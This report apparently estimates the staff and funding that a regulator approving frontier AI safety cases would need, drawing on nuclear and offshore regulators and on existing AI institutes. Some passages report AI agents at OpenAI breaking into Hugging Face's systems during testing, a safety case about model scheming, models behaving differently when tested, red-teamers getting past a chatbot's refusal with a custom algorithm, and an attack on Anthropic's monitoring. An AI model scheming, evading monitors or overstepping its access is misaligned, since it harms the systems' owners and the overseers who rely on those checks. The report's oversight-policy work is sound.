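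The paper also discusses the US Food and Drug Administration, which had $4.6 billion for medical product safety in 2024, slightly more than half of it from fees on companies. The agency oversees around 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities, so the paper concludes that an AI regulator would hardly need a budget that large.

That is surely right, but the comparison doesn't show what the budget should be. The agency spends about $153,000 a year per product, and at that rate regulating ten AI models would cost $1.5 million a year. The US government already spends more than six times that on a centre that only tests models and develops standards. Most of the 30,000 products are already on the market and presumably take far less work than new ones, whereas almost every frontier model is new.

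### What an assessor team would have to know

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The developer makes an "inability argument", claiming that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and build tools around it. An AI assistant also monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

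An evaluation specialist would ask whether the developer's tests drew out everything the model can do. A biologist would ask whether the tests covered the steps that hold back someone trying to make a biological weapon. A specialist in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended, would ask whether the model could have behaved differently because it was being tested. An interpretability specialist would examine what happens inside the model for evidence on the same question.

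A security specialist would ask who could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run it without the monitoring. A human factors specialist would ask how many alerts the staff member receives in a shift. Someone trained in safety arguments would then check whether the separate claims support the conclusion. For example, if the developer shows that the model can't help with four kinds of attack, the case still depends on there being no other kind it could help with.

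The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on where people do each kind of work.

| Discipline | Where a regulator could recruit | Scarce outside the laboratories? |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Government institutes, testing organisations, universities | Yes |
| Alignment | Universities, non-profit research groups | Very |
| Interpretability | Universities, non-profit research groups | Very |
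| Cyber security | Intelligence agencies, security companies | Partly; fewer people also know AI |
| Biology | Universities, defence laboratories | Partly; fewer people also know AI |
| Security of model weights | Intelligence agencies, cloud companies | Yes |
| Human factors | Nuclear, aviation and offshore industries | No |
| Safety argument | Nuclear, defence and rail industries | Less so, but the nuclear industry expects a shortage |

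Alignment and interpretability are the hardest to staff, partly because their methods are immature. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already make reasonable inability arguments, which hold that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once models are that capable, developers will have to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. No well-established methods exist for supporting those arguments, and even developers lack a detailed understanding of how their models work.

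A regulator can't hire assessors who have mastered a method that doesn't exist yet, even if it raises pay. But if the burden of proof lay with the developer, as it does with an offshore operator, the regulator wouldn't have to develop that method itself.

In the same sketch, the developer has to show that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. *Certified Safe* compares AI with commercial space launches, for which the FAA requires an expected number of casualties no higher than 0.0001, but says nobody has a reliable way to put probabilities on most AI risks. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer calculated such a figure, and will probably have to give it little weight.

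The regulator also needs people who can run tests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that many evaluations measure what a model can do but don't establish how that ability would lead to harm. He wants governments to be able to test each step from ability to harm so that they can audit developers effectively. He suggests automating evaluations to limit the cost.

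Cheap tests can mislead, however. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has found that the computing budget affects estimates of a model's cyber risk, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An assessor would need to know how much computing power a developer had used before accepting a reassuring result. To repeat such a test, the regulator would need a computing budget as well as qualified staff.

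### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. An older version of its website listed over 30 technical staff. The institute now lists more than 100, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. Its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, equal to 63% of ONR's income.

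According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in May 2026 reporters watched four of the lab's experts try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the experts turned to a custom algorithm. Such work is good preparation for judging a developer's claims about its safeguards, but a safety case assessor must also judge whether the tests, taken together, show that the model is safe enough.

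The institute tests models before release but is not a regulator. It relies on developers for access and has no legal power to stop a release. Caputo noted in 2025 that the government had promised a bill on frontier AI that year, but Parliament has not passed one.

In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. All three bodies will want people who understand both AI and security, so they could recruit from each other. An approving regulator set up in the next few years would have to compete with all three for staff.

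### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on a Politico report, says the Office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Office can also interview company staff during investigations.

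These powers don't amount to permissioning, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's agreement, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. A regulator that approved releases would have to examine every model the law covered, usually to a deadline, whereas the AI Office can choose which ones to investigate.

The EU AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only 36 work in the unit that evaluates the most capable models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), though tportal gives 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which is probably another count of the same team.

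The Commission has singled out four main risks: chemical, biological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Dividing 36 people evenly would put nine on each risk, and some of them must be lawyers and managers.

The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, which probably made it harder to recruit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. That needn't matter if his specialists are strong, since the head of a regulator doesn't have to be able to assess a model personally.

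The researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS that overseeing the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the team to 160 by 2030. These are the clearest recent staffing figures, but they come from people who want stronger enforcement, and neither report explains how the figures were calculated.

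### The American bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models and develops standards but doesn't license models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, which is ten times its current budget. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. His figure is an informed guess by a politician who supports the centre.

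New York is adding an office for frontier developers to its Department of Financial Services under the RAISE Act. The Act relies on developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report incidents. Like the other bodies, the office won't approve a safety case before a model is released.

| Body | Size | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Test models with the developer's agreement |
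| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, of whom about 36 oversee the most capable models | Demand access, order changes, fine developers, restrict or recall models |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year | Test models and develop standards |

### Developers' contributions

The three bodies in the table depend on public money rather than fees from developers, but developers have started to pay for some related work in Britain. The institute's Alignment Project had £27 million for outside research by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money supports about 60 research projects rather than the institute's own testers, which limits the conflict of interest.

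The biosecurity arrangement is larger. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a national initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, alongside £165 million of public money. Credits cost a developer little and are useful to researchers. But a regulator shouldn't depend on them, because a developer that dislikes a decision can withdraw them, which it couldn't do with a fee set by law.

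### Could a government hire enough experts?

People often object that no government could hire enough AI experts to judge the labs' work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with about 9% of all PhD holders. Dagens PS attributes the AI Office's slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales.

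The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit AI experts. It has more than tripled its technical staff and hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the world's "largest and best-funded team" working to understand advanced AI risks. One government has therefore hired about 100 technical staff, but the headcount doesn't show how many work in the scarcest disciplines, how long they stay, or how many candidates turned the institute down.

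The institute's success may also depend on the kind of work it offers. In a survey cited in *Certified Safe*, people with AI doctorates ranked government below universities and industry for career growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their research interests. The institute can offer research and close contact with new models, while a regulator's assessors would spend more time reading documents and defending decisions. The regulator could let them spend a day a week on research, but it would then need about a quarter more assessors to do the same work.

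Pay may be less of an obstacle than it seems. ONR advertises up to £100,032 for nuclear safety inspectors. If a regulator's pay scale stopped at £100,000 and a laboratory would pay the same person £300,000, matching the laboratory for the 20 scarcest specialists would cost an extra £4 million a year before pensions and tax. That is about 6% of the institute's annual budget. Some candidates would still say no, because laboratories can also offer shares and a regulator can't.

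A British regulator could afford this, but it would need permission to pay some staff three times as much as their colleagues. CAISI's more basic problem is the size of its budget. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably return to industry or research. Temporary staff bring recent knowledge, which matters in a fast-changing field. But if everyone stayed for two years, the centre would replace half its staff every year, compared with 6.1% at ONR. If a recruit needed six months to learn the job, training would take up a quarter of each tour. The arrangement suits people who run evaluations better than it suits senior assessors. Senior assessors need to remember what a developer promised for its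 previous model, and they may have to reject a safety case from a company they hope to join.

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why a regulator might need fewer experts than people fear:

- It would learn from confidential results on earlier models, though this wouldn't help with the first cases.
- It could ask developers to do much of the testing, so that only senior supervisors would need rare expertise. This is risky, because those supervisors would have to spot a misleading test in every discipline.
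- It could bring in academics for particular projects, though they may have less experience of the newest models.
- Few models would need approval at any one time, because training them costs so much.

The last reason may not hold for long. According to the same paper, training a model with the capabilities the law was meant to cover cost more than $150 million in 2024 but might cost $1 million by 2028. The regulator could then have far more applicants if it covered every such model, but it might miss dangerous ones if it raised the threshold to limit its workload. The paper leaves open whether a shortage of talent would defeat an AI regulator.

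### Licensed auditors

A government that can't recruit enough specialists could rely on ones employed elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders could supply evidence for a safety case, help the reviewer with a particular question, or review the whole case. They could also write a "risk case" setting out why the model may be unsafe, which would help the reviewer avoid simply following the developer's reasoning.

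A state could license private auditors, an approach California and Illinois have pursued. Licensing lets the state set standards for competence and exclude firms with conflicts of interest. Private auditors can also pay staff more than a public body can, and they aren't bound by its hiring rules.

But licensing doesn't increase the number of experts, and it may spread them more thinly. If five developers each used a different auditor, and each auditor needed two interpretability specialists, the auditors would need ten in total. A single regulator might need only four if the safety cases arrived at different times. Small developers could also struggle to find an auditor if the large ones had booked the best firms.

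Who appoints and pays the auditor matters at least as much as the licence. To stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, a regulator could assign the auditors itself and bill the developer for their work. The regulator would still have to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify the audits and judge their quality, and the state would need experts to decide which firms deserved a licence.

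### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies. An evaluator who sits near the testing team could learn things that a safety case leaves out, such as a failed experiment or how staff respond when a safety test threatens to delay a release.

Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, so that they don't become too close to the operator. But those inspectors work for a public body with legal powers. An evaluator who relies on an AI company's promise of access could lose that access if the company changed its mind, and can't order anyone to stop a release.

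A law could bring the promise closer to the nuclear arrangement by guaranteeing evaluators access and requiring them to report directly to the regulator. It should also let the regulator choose the evaluators and protect those who report unfavorable findings. The evaluators' reports would then help assessors decide which parts of a safety case to examine most closely.

However, embedding evaluators would require many scarce specialists. Placing three at each of five developers would take 15, nearly half as many people as the EU has overseeing the most capable models. The regulator would also need other specialists to judge the safety cases, because someone who has worked beside a developer's staff for a year may find it hard to reject their argument.

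## A worked estimate of staff and cost for a frontier AI regulator

The proposals for approving frontier AI safety cases don't specify how many people the regulator would need. Figures from ONR and HSE allow a rough estimate, but most of the inputs about AI have to be assumptions, so the estimate below illustrates a method rather than predicting a budget. It is for a hypothetical British regulator whose agreement a developer would need before releasing a frontier model.

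The calculation has two steps:

- Assessors = yearly assessment hours ÷ productive hours per assessor
- Total staff = assessors ÷ assessors' share of all staff

Productive hours are those an assessor spends on submissions and on overseeing developers. They leave out training, leave and internal meetings.

### The central case

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | Assumed |
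| Major submissions per developer each year | 3 | Assumed |
| Disciplines per major submission | 6 | Assumed |
| Hours per discipline | 400 | Assumed |
| Updates per developer each year | 4, at 600 hours each | Assumed |
| Oversight per developer each year | 3,000 hours | Assumed |
| Productive hours per assessor each year | 1,100 | Assumed |
| Assessors' share of staff | 61% | Sourced: ONR's inspectors in 2024 |
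| Operating cost per FTE | £157,000 | Calculated from ONR's 2025/26 accounts |

Each developer makes three major submissions, which take 2,400 hours each, or 7,200 in total. Updates take another 2,400 hours and overseeing the developer takes 3,000, so each developer requires 12,600 hours and all eight require 100,800. If each assessor covers 1,100 of those hours, the regulator needs 92 assessors. If assessors make up 61% of the staff, it employs 151 people.

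ONR spent £103.4 million in 2025/26 and had an average of 658 FTE staff, or about £157,000 per FTE. At that rate, 151 people would cost £23.7 million a year, or £235 for every hour of assessment. That hourly cost is close to the £218 that HSE charges chemical sites and well below its offshore rate of £332. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate as about $318, which is almost the same if a pound buys $1.35.

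The result is higher than the £179 an hour estimated earlier for ONR, mainly because it assumes fewer productive hours per assessor. 1,100 hours is about 150 days a year on developers' business, compared with the 180 days assumed for a nuclear specialist. AI assessors would probably need the extra 30 days or so to keep up with their field.

ONR's salaries may be too low for this work. Its staff costs came to about £116,000 per FTE, and doubling that figure would raise the AI regulator's total cost to about £41 million, or £410 an hour. That would allow median pay of around £174,000. The total would be lower if only the assessors needed higher pay, but would rise if the scarcest specialists accepted only what the laboratories offer.

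The 61%, from Parallel Parliament, may leave out some of ONR's inspectors, in which case an AI regulator would need fewer support staff. But it would also need engineers to run its testing systems, some of whom might not count as assessors.

The central cost excludes computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, costs thousands of dollars for some models. It also finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen dramatically, while the overall cost of running benchmarks has stayed constant or risen. If each major submission needed 100 test runs at £4,000 each, the 24 submissions would add £9.6 million a year, or 40% of the central cost. The number of runs and the cost per run are both assumptions, and a regulator that could make developers supply free computing would pay less.

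### Where the assumptions come from

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Microsoft have also signalled support for letting outside evaluators work inside developers. That makes six plausible candidates, and a total of eight leaves room for two newer or foreign companies.

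The oversight figure allows for nearly three assessors per developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of at least three areas: how well a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks (about 110 hours) attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. As a rough estimate, one exercise of that size in each of the three areas every quarter would take about 1,300 hours a year. That leaves 1,700 hours for reports, incidents and checking whether the developer fixed the problems assessors found. The estimate could be too low for a large company, because the METR assessment covered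 only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems.

The number of submissions, three major models and four updates a year, is a guess and the least supported assumption in the estimate. Using a single figure also obscures the difference between a company that releases something every few weeks and one that releases one model a year.

### Testing the 400 hours

In HSE's published offshore examples, assessing a whole safety case took between 133 and 1,110 hours, or 22 to 185 hours per discipline if divided among six disciplines. ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor took an estimated 163,000 hours across 21 disciplines, or about 7,800 each. The 400 hours per discipline assumed for AI is therefore about twice the figure for HSE's hardest example and a twentieth of ONR's. This range is too wide to settle the number, but working at ONR's depth can be ruled out because it would require more than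 1,000 assessors for the major submissions alone.

A review of an actual AI safety case is better evidence. Google DeepMind published a case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they put the total at about four person-months, or roughly 600 hours.

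The reviewers first read the case independently and noted their concerns. They then worked through each step of the argument, listed ways the model could cause harm, and looked for counterexamples. They found a gap of the kind a regulator would pay its assessors to find, in the premise that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Their counterexample was the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything.

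The review covered only one risk. If a major submission had to address the European Commission's four main risks and each took 600 hours to review, the total would be 2,400 hours, the same as in the central case. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests 400 hours per discipline is at least plausible.

A regulator could need more or fewer hours than these reviewers did. The reviewers spent some of their time learning the method and some on a formal weighing of the evidence, which produced results they didn't find directly useful. An experienced team would avoid some of that work. But the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and didn't see its hazard analysis or a description of the complete system. A regulator with the power to demand those documents would have to read them and probably repeat some of the tests.

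### A low and a high case

The low case assumes fewer developers and assessments about as deep as HSE's hardest offshore example. The high case assumes a less concentrated industry, more frequent releases and much deeper assessments, though these would still take only about an eighth of the hours per discipline that ONR spent on the UK HPR1000. All three cases assume 1,100 productive hours, six disciplines and that assessors make up 61% of staff.

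| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Major submissions per developer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hours per discipline | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Updates per developer | 3 at 300 hours | 4 at 600 hours | 8 at 1,000 hours |
| Oversight per developer | 1,500 hours | 3,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Total hours | 24,000 | 100,800 | 456,000 |
| Assessors | 22 | 92 | 415 |
| Total staff | 36 | 151 | 680 |
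| Yearly cost at ONR's staff costs | £5.7 million | £23.7 million | £107 million |
| Yearly cost with staff costs doubled | £9.8 million | £41 million | £186 million |

The regulator would be the size of the EU's present team for the most capable models in the low case, and slightly larger than ONR in the high case. The high cost is 19 times the low one because every input moves in the same direction. That is unlikely, but some inputs could well move together. For example, cheaper training could increase both the number of developers and the number of models each releases.

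In the low case, twenty-two assessors would also give each discipline only three or four people, so one resignation could remove a third of the regulator's capacity in interpretability or biology. A regulator this small would need contractors or shared posts even if its assessors had enough hours in total to do the work.

Other people's proposals come closest to the central case of 151 staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports a proposal to expand the EU's AI safety unit to 100 FTE and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. A German draft law proposed 100 FTE for the national body. These proposals support the central case only weakly, because the organisations don't approve models before release and have other duties. National bodies, for instance, will also run test environments for companies and answer their questions about the law.

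### What deadlines do to the numbers

The annual calculation assumes that work arrives evenly. A deadline can require many more people in a particular month.

An assessor who works 25 productive hours a week can do 150 hours of work in six weeks, so a major submission of 2,400 hours occupies 16 assessors for the whole six weeks. If six developers submit at once, the regulator needs 96 assessors for those submissions alone, which is four more than it employs in the central case and leaves nobody to assess updates or oversee developers.

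Only about 52 of the 92 assessors would be available, because the other 40 would be working on updates and oversight. Those 52 could finish the six submissions in about 11 weeks. To keep to six weeks without stopping its other work, the regulator would need another 44 assessors. That would mean employing about 72 more staff all year, including in quiet months, at an extra £11.3 million a year.

Six submissions in six weeks wouldn't be rare. If 24 submissions arrived at random over a year, the chance of six or more in a given six-week period would be about 6%. A year contains eight or nine such periods, so the chance of this happening in at least one of them would be roughly 40%. Developers also watch each other's releases and may hurry to respond to a rival's new model, which would make bunching more likely.

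The shortage would be worse within a single discipline. Each submission needs 400 hours from, say, alignment specialists, so reviewing one in six weeks would occupy nearly three of them, and reviewing six at once would occupy 16. The regulator couldn't recruit enough specialists in time, because hiring is slow. Dave and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal 2023.

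Recent reviews suggest that a review of a limited question can be finished in six weeks. On 12 March 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. The review covered the version dated 11 February, 29 days earlier (METR, 2026). But Anthropic had supplied a revised version on 3 March, and METR wrote a second review to cover the changes.

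The same thing happened with a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and development. METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, again in an original and an updated version. The dates show that a developer can change its argument while outsiders are still examining it, which adds work that the central case doesn't include. How many hours either review took can't be determined from the dates.

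A regulator could stop the clock on a review when it asks for missing evidence, and reset it when a developer makes a material change. It could also ask developers to book a slot several months ahead, and give a later slot to anyone who misses theirs. Booking would spread the work at little cost to the regulator. A developer would lose some freedom to choose its release date, and would probably object if a competitor had an earlier slot.

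### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one part of the central case at a time. The last two rows apply savings estimated for nuclear licensing to all of the AI regulator's assessment hours.

| Change | Total staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 151 | £23.7 million |
| Six major submissions per developer instead of three | 236 | £37.1 million |
| 800 hours per discipline instead of 400 | 236 | £37.1 million |
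| Twelve developers instead of eight | 226 | £35.5 million |
| A 1,200-hour assessment before training each major model | 193 | £30.3 million |
| Oversight doubled to 6,000 hours | 187 | £29.4 million |
| Eight updates per developer instead of four | 180 | £28.3 million |
| 1,332 productive hours instead of 1,100 | 125 | £19.6 million |
| 200 hours per discipline instead of 400 | 108 | £17.0 million |
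| AI assistance saves 17% of hours | 126 | £19.8 million |
| AI assistance saves 39% of hours | 92 | £14.4 million |

Release frequency and the depth of assessment have the largest effects on the estimate, because major submissions take 57% of the hours. The regulator can control the depth, but developers decide how often to release models, so the regulator's workload could double in a year without any change in the law. Caputo similarly argues that regulators will need more resources if the industry becomes less concentrated, because they will have to cover more companies.

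The regulator's workload depends as much on what counts as a major submission as on the number of models. *Certified Safe* argues that each deployment setting needs its own requirements. A model that customers can query over the internet raises different problems from one whose weights anyone can download. If a developer released the same model both ways and the regulator counted two submissions, the workload would rise without any new model.

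*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests involving the regulator earlier, before training starts. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval to start. If each of the 24 major models needed an extra assessment half as long as the main one, the regulator would need 42 more staff.

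A safety case that covers several models would reduce the work. Anthropic's argument about automated research applied to Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model, so METR didn't have to review the weaker models separately on that question. A regulator could likewise approve a range of capability and require a new case only when a model fell outside it. This would work well for arguments that a model can't do something dangerous, but less well for arguments about its behaviour, because a weaker model trained differently could behave worse.

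The regulator could vary its **sampling depth** between submissions. If it spent 2,400 hours on each developer's first major model of the year and 1,000 hours on each of the other two, concentrating on what had changed, it would save 22,400 hours and need 118 staff instead of 151. ONR's targeted assessment of the ageing reactor cores at Hartlepool is the nuclear equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. However, the assessors could miss a problem in the part that the developer described as unchanged.

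**AI assistance** could reduce the hours, but the available figures come from a model of how it might work. Dave and colleagues analysed 1,236 documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files on advanced reactors and built a working pilot. They compared three versions of the same review:

- The conventional process would cost $89 million and take 42 months.
- If the regulator and the applicant each used AI agents separately, the review would cost $54 million to $74 million, a saving of 17% to 39%, and take 21 months.
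- If the two sides' agents also exchanged questions and answers directly through a shared system, it would cost $21 million to $44 million and take 15 months. People would still make the decisions that matter for safety.

Most of the additional saving comes from speeding up the formal correspondence between the two organisations. The reactor company NuScale received about 4,000 formal requests for information about its design. An AI regulator would have some such correspondence, but its assessors would spend much of their time designing tests and deciding whether arguments were sound. Assuming the same savings on that work would be unwise.

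AI assistance has been less encouraging in a real investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A regulator would also have to decide whether to trust a model made by a developer it regulates, particularly if the safety case was about that model's honesty.

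A sensible regulator would therefore recruit for the full 100,800 hours and reduce its hiring later if AI tools proved to save staff time. It could measure the saving by giving the same past submission to two teams, only one of which has the tools, and comparing both the hours they take and the flaws they find.

### Where the comparison with nuclear and offshore breaks down

The estimate uses ONR's costs and its proportion of inspectors, but an AI regulator would divide its time very differently. HSE can spend twice as long inspecting an offshore installation over five years as it does on the longest assessment of a new safety case. In the central AI case, submissions and updates take 76% of the hours and oversight takes 24%, because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas an offshore platform stays in place for decades.

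An AI safety case also goes out of date because the developer is trying to increase some of the abilities that it claimed the model lacked. This is unusual. The owner of a gas platform, for example, doesn't want larger leaks. The Google DeepMind case relied partly on the model's limited situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and a regulator would need staff to look for that behaviour after approval.

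Offshore assessors know what counts as a major accident and where the platform ends. The Google DeepMind safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Until a regulator publishes definitions, its assessors will spend part of their 400 hours working out what the developer is claiming.

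The hazard can also arise earlier with AI than with a platform. A platform can't leak gas before it is built, so a regulator can prevent an accident by withholding permission to operate. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when a regulator that judged only releases would have had no submission to assess. This is a strong reason to protect the 3,000 hours of oversight when major submissions pile up, even though outsiders would notice a missed deadline more easily than missed oversight.

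Finally, a nuclear accident or an offshore explosion starts at a known site, while people anywhere can use a released model. If a developer stopped offering its models in Britain, criminals elsewhere could still use them to attack British companies. The regulator would still need to understand those models, even though the developer would no longer be a dutyholder.

### Charging eight developers

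Divided equally among eight developers, the central cost of £23.7 million would be about £3 million ($4 million) each. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Even a company just above that threshold would pay less than 1% of its revenue. The developers could afford the regulator, so the main difficulty is keeping its income steady with so few of them paying.

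Suppose the largest developer has 40% of the industry's AI revenue but submits no more work than the others. The table shows what that developer would pay and what would happen if it left. The mixed system raises 60% of the budget through a levy on revenue and the rest through hourly fees for submissions and updates. No company pays more than a quarter of the levy.

| Method | Largest developer pays | If it leaves |
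|---|---|---|
| Hourly fees | £3.0 million | The regulator loses £3.0 million, or raises its rate from £235 to £269 |
| Levy on AI revenue | £9.5 million | The other seven pay two-thirds more |
| Public grant | Nothing | Income doesn't change |
| Mixed system | £4.7 million | The regulator loses £1.2 million in fees, and the other seven pay a third more in levy |

Income from hourly fees would also fall if a developer stayed but released nothing. A company that postponed all its models for a year would pay only for oversight, about £0.7 million instead of £3 million. It makes sense for a cautious developer to pay less, but the regulator would need the same specialists when the postponed models arrived, and that year's fees wouldn't be enough to keep them.

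A **levy on revenue** avoids that problem but has to define which revenue counts. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so if the levy counted all revenue, those two would pay for most of the regulator. If it counted only AI revenue, companies that build AI into other products could argue about how much of the price to include. A developer could also have a dangerous model and very little revenue, so the levy would need a minimum payment.

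A levy on computing power would match the scale of a developer's work more closely than a levy on revenue, and it could start before a new company had any sales. But it would raise less as training became more efficient, even if the models became more dangerous. It would also charge developers for the computing they used on safety tests unless the law exempted those tests, and an exemption would give companies a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Revenue seems the better basis because it is easier to audit.

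New York's Department of Financial Services already recovers its operating expenses through levies on the companies it regulates, under the law set out in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. It divides the costs of insurance regulation among domestic insurers in proportion to their size or business. Dodd Frank Update reports that when the department began charging cryptocurrency companies, it planned to bill them five times a year, with four quarterly estimates and a final adjustment to actual expenses. If AI developers paid the department's new AI office in this way, the office would receive money every quarter without waiting for submissions.

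A **public grant** would protect the regulator's income if it lost a developer. At £23.7 million, the grant would be about a third of what the government spends on the AI Security Institute. But taxpayers would pay for work caused by some of the world's best-funded companies, and ministers could cut the grant.

The mixed system would limit each of these problems. To raise £9.5 million from 76,800 hours of work on submissions and updates, the regulator would charge about £123 an hour. That rate would cover only part of the cost of each extra hour, so the regulator would have less reason to prolong an assessment. If any one of the eight fee payers left, a reserve of 5% of yearly spending would replace its fees for a year.

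The levy also needs protection against a developer leaving. The law could require a departing developer to pay its share for another 12 months, which would give the regulator time to reduce its staff or find new work for them. It could also commit the government to cover any further shortfall for a limited period, so that the remaining developers didn't face a sudden increase. The regulator would be under the most pressure to be lenient if a large developer threatened to leave during an assessment. Both measures would weaken that threat, provided they were in law before the first submission.
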